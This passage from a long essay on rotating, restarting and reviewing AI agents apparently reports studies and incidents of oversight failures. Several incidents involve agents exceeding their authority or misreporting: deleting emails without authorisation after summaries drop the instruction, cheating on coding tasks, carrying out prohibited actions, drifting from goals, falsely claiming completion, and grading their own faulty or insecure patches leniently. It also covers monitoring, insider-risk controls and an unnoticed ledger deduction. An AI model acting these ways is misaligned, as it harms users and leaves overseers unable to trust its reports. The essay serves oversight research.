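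Gipper and colleagues report that earlier studies of partner rotation had variously found better audits, worse audits and no change. CPA Practice Advisor (2020), a trade publication, describes another American study that found some evidence that audit quality falls under a new partner, possibly because the new partner knows less about the client.

Replacing the whole accounting firm brings in a more independent view but loses more knowledge. Gipper, Hail and Leuz found that a new firm was more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's financial controls, but that inspectors were also more likely to find faults in the new firm's work. Companies that change auditors may already be in trouble, so the change may not have caused either result. In 2003, the US General Accounting Office considered making such changes compulsory but concluded that this might not be the most efficient way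 to improve audits, given the cost and the loss of knowledge (Lennox, *Auditor tenure and rotation*).

The five-year rule may still be useful despite the flat results for partners. Every partner in the data was subject to it, so nobody knows how the same people would have behaved with no limit on how long they could keep a client. The prospect of a successor may have kept standards up throughout the five years, and the threat of lawsuits and inspections may have done so too.

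### What rotation depends on

A successor needs a reason to look for faults. A new officer at the Argentine bank could safely report bad news in her first six months, but after that the news would start to count against her, so she had a reason to look early. A new audit partner has less to gain from finding a mistake in last year's audit, because one of her colleagues led that audit and her own firm approved it. This could help explain why fresh looks find so little.

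She also needs records showing that the fault was there before she arrived, or she may get the blame for it. The new managers in India seem to have been wary of the loans they inherited. Even after repaying, these farmers waited about a month longer than other borrowers for their next loan.

Rotation also changes what people report only if the person leaving cares about being found out. In Argentina, the oldest quarter of the officers, those over 38, did not change their ratings as the deadline approached, and bad news did not significantly affect their careers, whoever reported it. All but one of the bank's officers stayed there throughout the seven years of records, so the bank could still act on what a successor found. At the Indian bank, length of service mattered more for promotion than anything else, which may have weakened the incentive to lend carefully. Whether expecting an inspection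 affects an AI agent's work is a separate question, because an agent has no career to protect.

Because the threat of rotation alone changed the ratings, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini suggest that a bank could rotate officers at random, which would move fewer of them and lose less of their knowledge of borrowers. Random moves might also reduce the problem in India, since a manager could not tell which loans she would leave behind. Some Indian managers did move early and unexpectedly, and the loans they left to their successors defaulted less often than loans left by managers who had served their full term, although the researchers did not know why the bank had moved those managers early.

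## How errors persist in an AI agent that is never interrupted

A break may refresh an anaesthetist, but a pause alone has no such effect on an AI agent. The language model inside it computes each next word from the text in its context window, in the same way after a thousand steps as after one. If the harness stopped an agent on Friday and resumed it on Monday with the same context, the pause would not affect what the model did next. (Its output is partly random, so it might choose different words, but that could have happened without the pause.) An interruption can help only if it changes the context.

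Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that mistakes in a model's context can cause it to make more mistakes, although models that reason before answering mostly avoided this in the simplest test. For recent models, there is stronger evidence that users' instructions can be lost when the harness summarises a long run.

### How a misread figure becomes a fact

Suppose the agent that misread the killifish's lifespan as years instead of months has to recommend an animal for a two-year study of ageing. It rules out the killifish because a fish that lives four to six years would outlive the study. It then chooses mice, draws up a schedule and works out a budget. Each later step would be sensible if the lifespan were right.

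Compaction then leaves a summary that lists killifish as unsuitable because they live four to six years. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that whatever a summary discards no longer reaches the model in later steps. Here, that includes the article and the step where the agent misread it. The lifespan figure now looks like a finding, with a schedule and a budget that match it.

Later the agent reads a remark that killifish are among the shortest-lived laboratory vertebrates. It could reopen the original article, if its tools allow it, or decide that the remark must be about another species and continue with the budget. Researchers have measured several parts of this process separately.

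### Errors planted in a model's history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a simple task to test whether earlier mistakes cause later ones. Models were given a dictionary that assigned each five-letter word a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and replied with the new total. If "alarm" was 88 and "coach" was −31, the correct replies were 88 and then 57.

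All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Some decline comes from compounding alone. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes n steps without error with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, that probability falls to 50% after 69 steps.

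The accuracy of each single step also fell, which compounding alone would not cause. The researchers counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Either the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it had to be making the models less accurate.

The researchers separated these explanations by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, choosing what proportion would be wrong, and measuring accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

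Larger models were much less affected by length. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and another model with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy also fell as the planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from training, much of which rewards models for predicting the most likely continuation of a text. A page of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum, and a larger model may be better at picking up that pattern.

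A Gemma3 model stayed accurate for longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in its context. This suits a running total, because the model needs only the last total and the dictionary, but many real tasks depend on information from much earlier turns.

Asking models to check themselves worked less well. The researchers told the models on every turn to verify their previous total and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checking filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering gained almost nothing, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

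These reasoning models had little to gain, because their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was a planted error. Prompting an ordinary model to think step by step did not give the same protection. The researchers suggest that training by trial and error may have taught the reasoning models to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The harness also removed the models' earlier reasoning from the context, which the researchers think may have led them to approach each turn more independently. The models did not refer back to their earlier answers in their reasoning.

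This is a major qualification because developers now commonly use reasoning models as agents. However, the task made earlier answers easy to ignore, because every word and number the model needed was still in the context. The killifish agent, by contrast, would have had to reopen the article to work out the lifespan again after compaction.

The evidence from more realistic tasks is rougher. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on an online shopping test and 48% on a test set in a simulated household. They looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes, but an agent can do that for other reasons, such as not knowing how to do the task.

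### Which parts of a long task fail

Keeping a running total requires looking up, adding and remembering, so a wrong total does not show which one failed. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored them separately in a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, a small model, with reasoning turned off.

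In 20 runs, the model never lost count, and its copying and adding stayed roughly steady, but it got worse at recognising duplicates. The chance of a first error of this kind rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The model missed more duplicates when the original record was far back, and it began to report new codes as old ones. The rise remained when Serval excluded every step that followed a mistake of any kind, though this left only five late errors on each of the two computers he used. Past errors are therefore probably not the only reason long runs deteriorate.

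Serval then raised one count in the model's history, at about step 100, by ten, for example from 101 to 111. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. This is not very surprising, because the task amounted to adding one to the previous count. When a reminder of the true count appeared before every later message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

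A single reminder was less reliable. Inserting irrelevant text before every record made the model lose count in 15 of 20 runs. Serval gave it the correct count once, just after the first error. The reminder had no effect in five of those runs, and in four others the model recovered but later lost count again. In a separate set of runs with the same irrelevant text and a reminder before every message, the model never lost count. These reminders gave the true count, which a real harness may not have. If a researcher corrects the killifish figure once in a message, the old figure may still be in the notes, the schedule and the budget.

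### Wrong turns in long conversations

The models in these counting tasks had all their instructions from the start. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when a user gives the details one at a time. In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that gets all these details at once can work out that Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, the model may already have answered three hours.

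The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming and summarising. Scores were 39% lower on average when the details of a task came one at a time. Putting the same details in a single message lowered scores by only about 5%, so their wording was not the main problem. The models tended to give complete answers too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too much on those answers.

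The models mainly became less reliable. A model's score in its best conversations fell by 16%, but the gap between its best and worst conversations about the same problem more than doubled. Reasoning had helped with Sinha's sums, but here the two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. Restating all the details at the end raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59% to 77%, below the 93% it reached when it got them all at the start.

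Newer models still have this problem. Li, Li and colleagues repeated the test with five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026). When the details came gradually, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 percentage points, Grok 4.5 lost 16, and the older GPT-4o lost 19.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own replies caused the failures. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Removing the replies helped a lot when the model had to call software functions. It made results worse on programming tasks, perhaps because an early draft of a program is useful even if it contains mistakes. The average gain over all tasks was only about three points.

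Replacing one reply turned 76 of a selected group of 157 failed conversations into successes. Some of these successes may have been luck, because the researchers had several replies to try in each conversation and a rerun can succeed by chance. But in a smaller comparison with Qwen3-14B, the edited conversations did better than unedited reruns.

Users also change their minds. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), the simulated user revised details and switched between related tasks. GPT 5.5's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 99% to 80.5%. On software repairs it fell only from 86% to 80%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 86% to 84%, a difference of one task in 50. Reminding GPT 5.5 of everything the user currently wanted improved its database queries, but not to the level it reached with a single request.

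Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the problem comes from the interaction between users and models, not from the models' abilities. If they are right, an agent that works alone from a complete brief should be less affected. But such an agent still learns about its task gradually, from files and tool results, and it can settle on an explanation before reading the file that contradicts it. None of these conversation tests measures how often this happens.

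### Instructions that disappear from the summary

An agent can also go wrong because its context no longer contains something it needs. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that an agent called OpenClaw had started deleting her emails even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, but not to act until told. When its context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness summarised it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions.

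The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those and in 28 of the other 75. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so keeping an instruction in the context does not guarantee that the agent will follow it.

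In wider tests, mostly of smaller open models, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. They kept more when the text was short or the instruction came near the end. Wang and colleagues largely solved this part of the problem with a separate small model that listed the user's constraints and attached the list to every summary, which preserved more than 90% of the constraints.

Larger commercial models also lose instructions, some far more than others. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original version. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 of the three rules. Those by GPT-5.4 left out 1.8 and those by GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7, even though the harness explicitly prompted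 for constraints that should persist.

About one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Each new summary drew on the previous one, so a missing rule could not reappear. Some of the increase may also come from the mix of models, if the models that compacted most often also dropped the most rules.

Test scores barely reflect the information lost when an agent's history is compacted into a summary. Changing when compaction happened made no clear difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, but early compaction lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a test of reproducing research papers from about 0.60 to 0.38. An agent can reread its program files to see what it has built, but a rule in the user's first message may exist nowhere else. Salle and colleagues found the same difference in 44 real programming sessions, where summaries dropped 6% of the features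 users had asked for but 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone.

The cheating in these tests began before the first compaction, so the missing rules did not cause it. The inbox experiment is better evidence that losing an instruction changes behaviour, and *Governance Decay* (2026) reports the same pattern across seven model families. Agents refused a prohibited action while the policy was in their context and carried it out after a summary dropped the policy. Reasoning may not help much here. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) found that turning it on raised scores in long dialogues by 7 to 14 percentage points, but the gains were smallest where the model had to hold back from acting.

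An agent may also drift away from a goal that is still in its context. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured this over more than 100,000 tokens and found that every agent drifted more when it was under pressure to pursue something else. Recent models resist such pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that in a simulated hedge fund they usually kept to their goal of maximising profit, but often abandoned it when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Even a capable agent may therefore need safeguards against picking up drift from the log of the agent it replaces.

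None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2. The Rakuten manager praised an earlier version, Fable 5, for noticing mistakes, not for keeping instructions through compaction.

### How far the likeness to human fixation holds

Laban's conversations most closely resemble human fixation. The models had the later details in their context but kept to answers they had given too early, much as the crew at Three Mile Island kept believing the valve was shut. Outside help also seems to work similarly for models and people. The crews in the nuclear simulators needed it, and *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites research in which models struggled to correct themselves unaided but often could once they knew where the error was.

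Once the agent no longer has the article, the killifish error is harder to call fixation, because the agent has also lost the clearest cue for revising it. The agent is then more like the day crew at Texas City, who had a one-line log. An agent that has lost an instruction resembles the night crew on Piper Alpha, who never saw the warning about the missing valve.

The decline that Sinha and colleagues measured looks more like fatigue, because accuracy falls as the work goes on, but fatigue would not explain why the largest models recovered almost completely when the researchers corrected the record of their earlier answers. Correcting a tired doctor's notes would not make the doctor less tired. The planted errors made the models less accurate at adding the next number, but did not give them a mistaken theory to defend.

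Unlike a control-room crew, a model has no reputation to protect by defending its earlier decisions, though it may still judge its own work leniently. Its history can also be edited, and a context reset can remove nearly all of it. An operator's memory can't be edited so that a shift can be rerun, but Li and colleagues did roughly that with a model by replacing single replies. The difficulty was knowing which reply to replace. In failed conversations, 58% of the replacements made no difference and 11% made the result worse.

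## Restarting or replacing an AI agent

A context reset starts a new run with only a written note, so nobody has to find the faulty part of the agent's history. In 2025, resets gave some coding agents something like a shift change. Anthropic then dropped them because newer models could finish their tasks without them, and it published no count of the mistakes that resets had caught. The note is also a weak point, because the run that made the mistakes writes it.

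### How Anthropic adopted restarts and dropped them

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes two problems that arose when the company tried to get Claude to build whole web applications over many sessions, including a copy of Anthropic's own chat site. Some sessions attempted everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, a new session would sometimes look at what already existed and declare the job finished, because it had no memory of how much remained to be done.

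Anthropic's remedy was a better handover. The first session wrote a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing, and started a progress file. Each later session read both, picked one unfinished feature, built it, tested it and updated the files. Anthropic instructed these later sessions to change only whether a feature in the list was marked as passing.

Anthropic also recommended starting each session by testing the application left by the previous one. For the chat site, Claude started the server, opened a new chat, sent a message and checked that a reply arrived. If the application was broken, Claude could repair it before adding anything. This is the part of the design most like a nurse checking the drip at the start of a shift. The test covered only basic functions, so a badly designed application that still answered messages would pass.

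In a 2026 post, Anthropic says it used resets, even though compaction was available, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety". The habit could persist after compaction because the same run continued. A reset solved the problem but used more tokens, added delay and complicated the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the habit, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, by two Anthropic staff (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), dates the change to the next model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that the resets "had become dead weight".

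That is a fair verdict on resets as a cure for stopping early, but Anthropic never assessed them as error checks. It judged them by whether the agent kept working and how good the finished application was, and its accounts don't compare the mistakes left in builds with and without resets. A hospital whose nurses never got tired might likewise abolish shift changes without checking whether the handovers had also been catching errors. Anthropic did have a separate evaluator agent test the work, but an agent in a continuous session never gets a new start at which it could test the work it inherited.

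The coding-software company Cursor ran hundreds of agents for close to a week to build a web browser. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue, and the next cycle then started fresh. He says the system still needs "periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision". In a second post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin adds that some agents in an early version went in counterproductive directions and could not correct themselves until the next cycle. This suggests that starting again corrected some of them.

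Cursor later let the lead agent run continuously, removed the judge, and told agents to rewrite their notes often and challenge their assumptions. The lead agent then began to pause at random, refuse to plan, and claim to have finished when it had not. Lin blames the number of jobs it had. That may be right, but the agent had also lost its fresh starts and its judge, so the causes are hard to separate. Lin's posts also contain no error counts.

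### How a note passes on mistakes

A false belief written into a note can make later work worse. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) studied agents that learn by writing notes in memory files, and found that some did worse after 30 hours than agents with no experience. One agent had written in its file that placing blocks could not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers, but they had to know which belief was false before they could remove it.

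Plans can pass on mistakes too. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the first session in Anthropic's earlier harness could list hundreds of features that forced later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. The list stopped later sessions from finishing too early, but it also discouraged them from questioning the plan.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much of what agents learn is passed on through a series of notes. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. One has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials, but the agent has to discover this by trying things and watching what changes. The weakest model reached the goal in 0.6% of attempts without help and in 95.8% when given the rules in at most 300 characters. A short note could therefore contain everything the agent needed.

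Liu then compared one agent that made eight attempts and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that made one attempt each, passing a 300-character note to the next. All six models learned less in the chain, which ended up about as far along as the single agent had been after four attempts.

Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writer could also read the record of every earlier attempt, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest, at least for the stronger models. Changing the agent did not cause the loss, since the chain did as well as the single agent when each new agent received the full record of earlier attempts.

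A new copy of the same model, given the same record, performed about as well as the old one. This is encouraging for replacing an agent without losing its knowledge, but it also suggests that the replacement itself brought no benefit. The tasks tested learning, so they do not show how often a new copy would notice a specific mistake in work that looked finished.

### A bad note and a better one

Suppose the agent that misread the killifish's lifespan is about to run out of context. It might leave this note:

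> The task is to recommend an animal for the ageing study. I reviewed all eight organisms and chose mice. Killifish are unsuitable because they live 4–6 years. The schedule is done and the budget is half done. The next steps are to finish the budget and write the report.

This note would be a reasonable response to a typical compaction prompt. The prompt in *RECAP* (2026), a study of training agents to work with compaction, has the agent record progress, key decisions, constraints, next steps and any data or references needed to continue, but includes no instruction to record what might be wrong. A new run given this note would probably finish the budget for the mice.

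A better note makes the decision easier to check:

> The goal, in the user's words, is "Recommend one animal for an ageing study that must finish within two years." I chose mice, but the user has not approved the choice. I have drafted the schedule and finished half the budget. I rejected killifish on the grounds that they live 4–6 years, but the killifish review says "four to six months" under "Lifespan". The rejection rests on this one figure. Another article calls killifish among the shortest-lived laboratory vertebrates, and I have not explained why. Before continuing, please restate the goal, the reason for rejecting killifish and the first thing you will check.

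The new run might then write that the study must finish within two years, that the note rejects killifish for living too long, and that the quoted passage gives months instead of years. It would reopen the review before spending more time on the budget. The first run didn't have to notice its own mistake, because copying the original words let the next run see the contradiction. The restatement at the end serves the same purpose as the receiver's summary in I-PASS.

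Without the line about approval, a new run might take "mice chosen" to mean that the user had agreed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes research in which rewriting an agent's memory kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) includes a prompt to list each approval the agent requested and the exact answer, or "none".

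Extra headings won't fix every note. In Liu's experiments, telling the writer to record evidence or keep a ledger of what it had confirmed made little difference. Those agents often hadn't worked out the rule, so they had no rule to record. The killifish agent has an easier task, because the correct figure is in a sentence it can copy. It might still copy the sentence wrongly, or choose one that supports its mistake. A harness could catch a copying error by searching the stored article for the quotation. *Slipstream* (2026) proposes a broader check that compares summaries with the record of the run.

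### What an event log adds

A successor that has only the note lacks anything the first run left out. In Anthropic's hosted service for agents, the harness also records the session in an append-only log, which adds new events without changing old ones. The service keeps this log outside both the harness and the container where Claude works, so if the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. According to Anthropic, Claude can also read what happened before a particular action. In the killifish example, a new run could find the step where the lifespan first appeared and compare the figure with the article.

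Restarting an agent doesn't ensure that it checks the earlier work, though. If it just resumes from the last event, the log serves only as a saved state. To review the work, the agent needs an instruction to trace particular claims back to their source, starting with those that the most work depends on.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) tested what successor agents can do with different kinds of record. They interrupted coding agents at 181 points in 75 software repair tasks. Each successor received the files as the interrupted agent left them, and some also received the full event record, a free-form summary or a structured note. The researchers told successors to treat this material as historical evidence and verify it.

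When one agent running the open model Qwen took over from another, it solved 46% of the tasks with the files alone, 53% with the full record and about 51% with either kind of note. The full record cut the median number of steps and tool results from 99 to 41. It also lengthened the first prompt to a median of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for the notes. On average, then, knowing what the first agent had done helped more than it misled. The experiment did not measure how often a successor found a mistake in its predecessor's reasoning.

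Keeping everything can be harmful when the record consists of conclusions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites research in which agents whose memory stores only added entries did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Agents did better when the system withdrew contradicted entries. A conclusion such as "killifish are unsuitable" may stop being true, while a log entry that the agent opened an article at two o'clock remains true. It makes sense to keep the record of events unchanged and rewrite the conclusions from it, as Liu recommends for summaries of unfinished work.

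### Compulsory leave for an agent

Suppose an agent compares a shop's deliveries with its supplier's invoices every night. The supplier always charges for 40 more items than it delivers. Early on, the agent decided that the difference was breakage, and its memory file now contains an instruction to deduct 40 from the invoiced number before comparing the totals. The totals match every night, so nobody asks about the missing items.

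Restarting the agent would not expose this, because the new run would read the memory file and deduct 40. Compulsory leave for a bank clerk requires a long enough absence, no access, a stand-in who does the work, and records the clerk could not have altered. A restart ends the old run but meets almost none of these conditions. The new run uses the same passwords, reads a memory file that the agent can edit, and follows the old run's instructions, as if a clerk on leave had phoned a colleague to say which payment to move. The new run is also hardly a different worker. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the two "agents" in its 2025 harness had the same tools and system prompt and differed only in their first user prompt.

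To give the agent proper leave, the shop would suspend the agent's passwords and scheduled scripts. Another agent would then compare the original invoices with the warehouse's counts, without seeing the memory file. It would find 40 items missing on the first night and report them. One night is enough here because the deduction happens every night. Somebody outside the first agent's control would also have to receive the report, or the first agent could explain the difference away when it came back.

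Some of the necessary tools already exist. Anthropic's hosted service keeps passwords and access tokens outside the container where Claude's code runs, mainly to protect them from attackers, but this could also make it easier to suspend an agent. The restart mechanism also needs protection. In another experiment, Anthropic used a loop that was supposed to relaunch Claude forever, but Claude once accidentally shut down the program that ran the loop.

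Leaving out the memory file creates extra work. In the trials with Qwen, successors without a note, working only from the files, needed almost twice as many steps and tool results as those with one. Withholding the notes at every restart would therefore add a lot of work, but an occasional test may be manageable. The shop could restore the memory file afterwards, so it would lose nothing permanently. It could also let the first agent continue on a copy of the data and compare the two results, whereas a bank cannot have the same clerk both at work and on leave.

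Job rotation could work in a similar way. If the shop has two warehouses, it could swap the agents that check them. An agent that had never made a deduction for breakage might question the 40 missing items, even if both agents ran on the same model. The swap would fail if each agent received the other's memory file along with the job.

An AI agent can also be restored to an earlier version. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) describes a coding agent session that twice reached its maximum size. Instead of starting again, the researcher replaced the session file with a smaller version from 18 December, to keep some of what the agent had learned. The researcher did this to get past the size limit, but the same method could remove a mistake if somebody knew roughly when it happened.

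An agent is poorly placed to decide when it needs a restart. *CTXAgent* (2026) cites research in which open-weight models did not notice that their context had degraded unless prompted to check. It adds that stronger models may need less help. Restarting on a fixed schedule would avoid relying on the agent's judgement.

### Bringing in a different model

Replacing an agent with a different model is closer to bringing in a different worker, though the new model may perform worse. KC and Budathoki began all their main trials with a Qwen agent. Given only the files, a Gemma successor solved 43% of the tasks and a Devstral successor 34%, compared with 46% for another Qwen agent. With the full record, Gemma and Devstral each solved 49%. The models differ in ability, so these figures don't isolate the effect of switching, but they do show that switching without a good record can reduce the number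 of tasks solved. No kind of note worked best for every successor, so a team would have to test the pair of models it planned to use.

If one model is clearly the best at a job, regularly rotating agents means giving some of the work to a weaker one. Giving each replacement the previous agent's full record also restores some of the risk that rotation is meant to reduce, since capable agents can pick up goal drift from a weaker agent's history. A replacement could start with the original instructions and data, and consult the record only after reaching its own conclusion.

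In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks, the term security staff use for people who could do harm with access they legitimately have. His reason is that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, even without malice. Companies already address this risk by limiting what employees can reach and logging what they do, and Nadella says they should place similar controls outside the model.

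Several of Nadella's principles would help with the shop's problem. Under them, no important outcome should depend on a single model, and no model should check its own work. Every meaningful action should leave tamper-proof evidence that people can read, and no single model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence used to judge it. The agent that deducts 40 items and also writes the note explaining why would violate this last principle.

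The essay calls for an "emergency brake" that lets an authorised person pause a model mid-task, but it does not mention compulsory leave or rotation. People usually use a brake when they already suspect a problem, while compulsory leave can reveal one that nobody suspected. A company could follow the essay's advice on logs and permissions and still let the same agent run for months without anyone else doing its job.

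*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, published in 2025 by the British defence think tank RUSI, made a similar comparison. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* applied it to American government agencies in June 2026 and recommended evaluation before and during use, as well as monitoring. Nadella has a commercial interest in the argument because Microsoft promotes Agent 365, a product for governing agents centrally. But the case for outside controls doesn't depend on buying that product, and he warns in his essay against relying on one opaque model to watch another.

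### Whether expecting an inspection makes an agent more candid

An AI agent's instructions affect what it writes, even though it has no career to protect as the Argentine loan officers did. If the harness included a notice that another model would compare every claim with the log, the agent might check more claims and admit more doubts. Developers could strengthen this effect in training by rewarding models for disclosing mistakes and penalising them for hiding mistakes.

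It could also make the notes worse. An agent might list twenty trivial doubts and bury the important one among them, or write whatever seemed likely to satisfy the inspector. Like the Indian bank managers, it might take more care over what a successor could check and less over everything else. If an agent were candid only when it expected an inspection, its notes would also misrepresent the runs that nobody inspected.

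Neither handover experiment settles this. Liu varied what the writer could read and what it had to record, while KC and Budathoki varied what the successor received. To test it directly, researchers could give many agents the same tasks, plant a few misleading details in the material, and warn a random half that another agent would check their work. The researchers would then compare every note with the log, whether or not an inspection followed. They would need to count disclosed mistakes and false alarms separately, and grade some work that the warning did not cover.

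If the warning worked by itself, a company could inspect a small random sample of runs and still get better notes from the rest. Employees eventually learn whether promised inspections happen, but a new run has only its context and training. A false warning might therefore keep working until a memory file recorded that no inspections had taken place.

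## Review by a fresh session or a different model

The cheapest way to inspect an agent's work is to show it to a fresh session of the same model, which sees the finished work but not the record of producing it. Models judge their own work more leniently when that record is in their context, as it is in a same-session review, and a fresh session removes much of this leniency. But it doesn't give the model any new knowledge, and in an experiment with planted errors, fresh sessions missed nearly three-quarters of them. A different model finds some of the errors that fresh sessions miss, but models from rival companies share more mistakes than independent reviewers would.

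### Judging the same work in a new context

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to judge the same actions presented in different ways. In one test, the models wrote patches (small changes to a program) for real software problems and scored each patch for correctness. A model scored its patch either in the same reply or in its next one, after a follow-up question. For comparison, it also scored the patch in a new context, where the patch appeared in a user's message.

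Software tests showed which patches worked. The researchers used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the scores separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The figure was 0.99 when the model scored patches in a new context, 0.92 when it scored a patch in the reply after writing it, and 0.89 when it did both in the same reply.

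Most of the change came from higher scores for faulty patches, the ones a reviewer needs to catch. In another test, comments hidden in the code led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but at 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

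When the patch was in a new context, telling the model who wrote it made little difference. The average score typically stayed within half a point whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody. The bias depends on where the work appears in the conversation, so a harness can avoid most of it by moving the work to a new context and does not need to hide who wrote it.

A developer could easily overlook the problem. When models scored code that another model had written, AUROC was 0.99 even when the code appeared in the position of their own earlier reply. A monitor tested on a fixed set of examples would therefore look more reliable than it is on its own output. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple exchanges and did not test long runs or compaction, so the size of the bias after a week's work is unknown.

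### Errors a model corrects only for other people

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found a similar bias in how models correct mistakes. He put the same error, such as a claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. A model that did so in 80% of cases when the user made the error, but only 28% when the error seemed to be its own, would have what Tsui calls a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average for 14 open models that do not reason before answering was 64.5%.

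These models could correct the errors but usually didn't. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Tsui blames the training data, because most examples that teach models to answer questions contain no corrections. Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 examples that contained corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

Two of Tsui's other results make the finding less alarming for current agents. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and the 64.5% was measured on errors that Tsui inserted, many of them obvious. When a user's message contained the models' own natural, uncorrected errors, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, in which case a new context would not help.

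Khullar and colleagues, by contrast, found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. The two results are compatible because Tsui's models were still working out an answer, while Khullar's were grading finished work. A model can be good at correcting itself as it works and still be lenient about the errors that remain.

### How many errors a fresh session finds

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh-session review on whole pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean, and Song had five errors planted in each, 150 in all. One program was supposed to count business days but included Saturdays. The same model then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

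| Review | Share of planted errors found | Share of findings that matched a planted error | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, work and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

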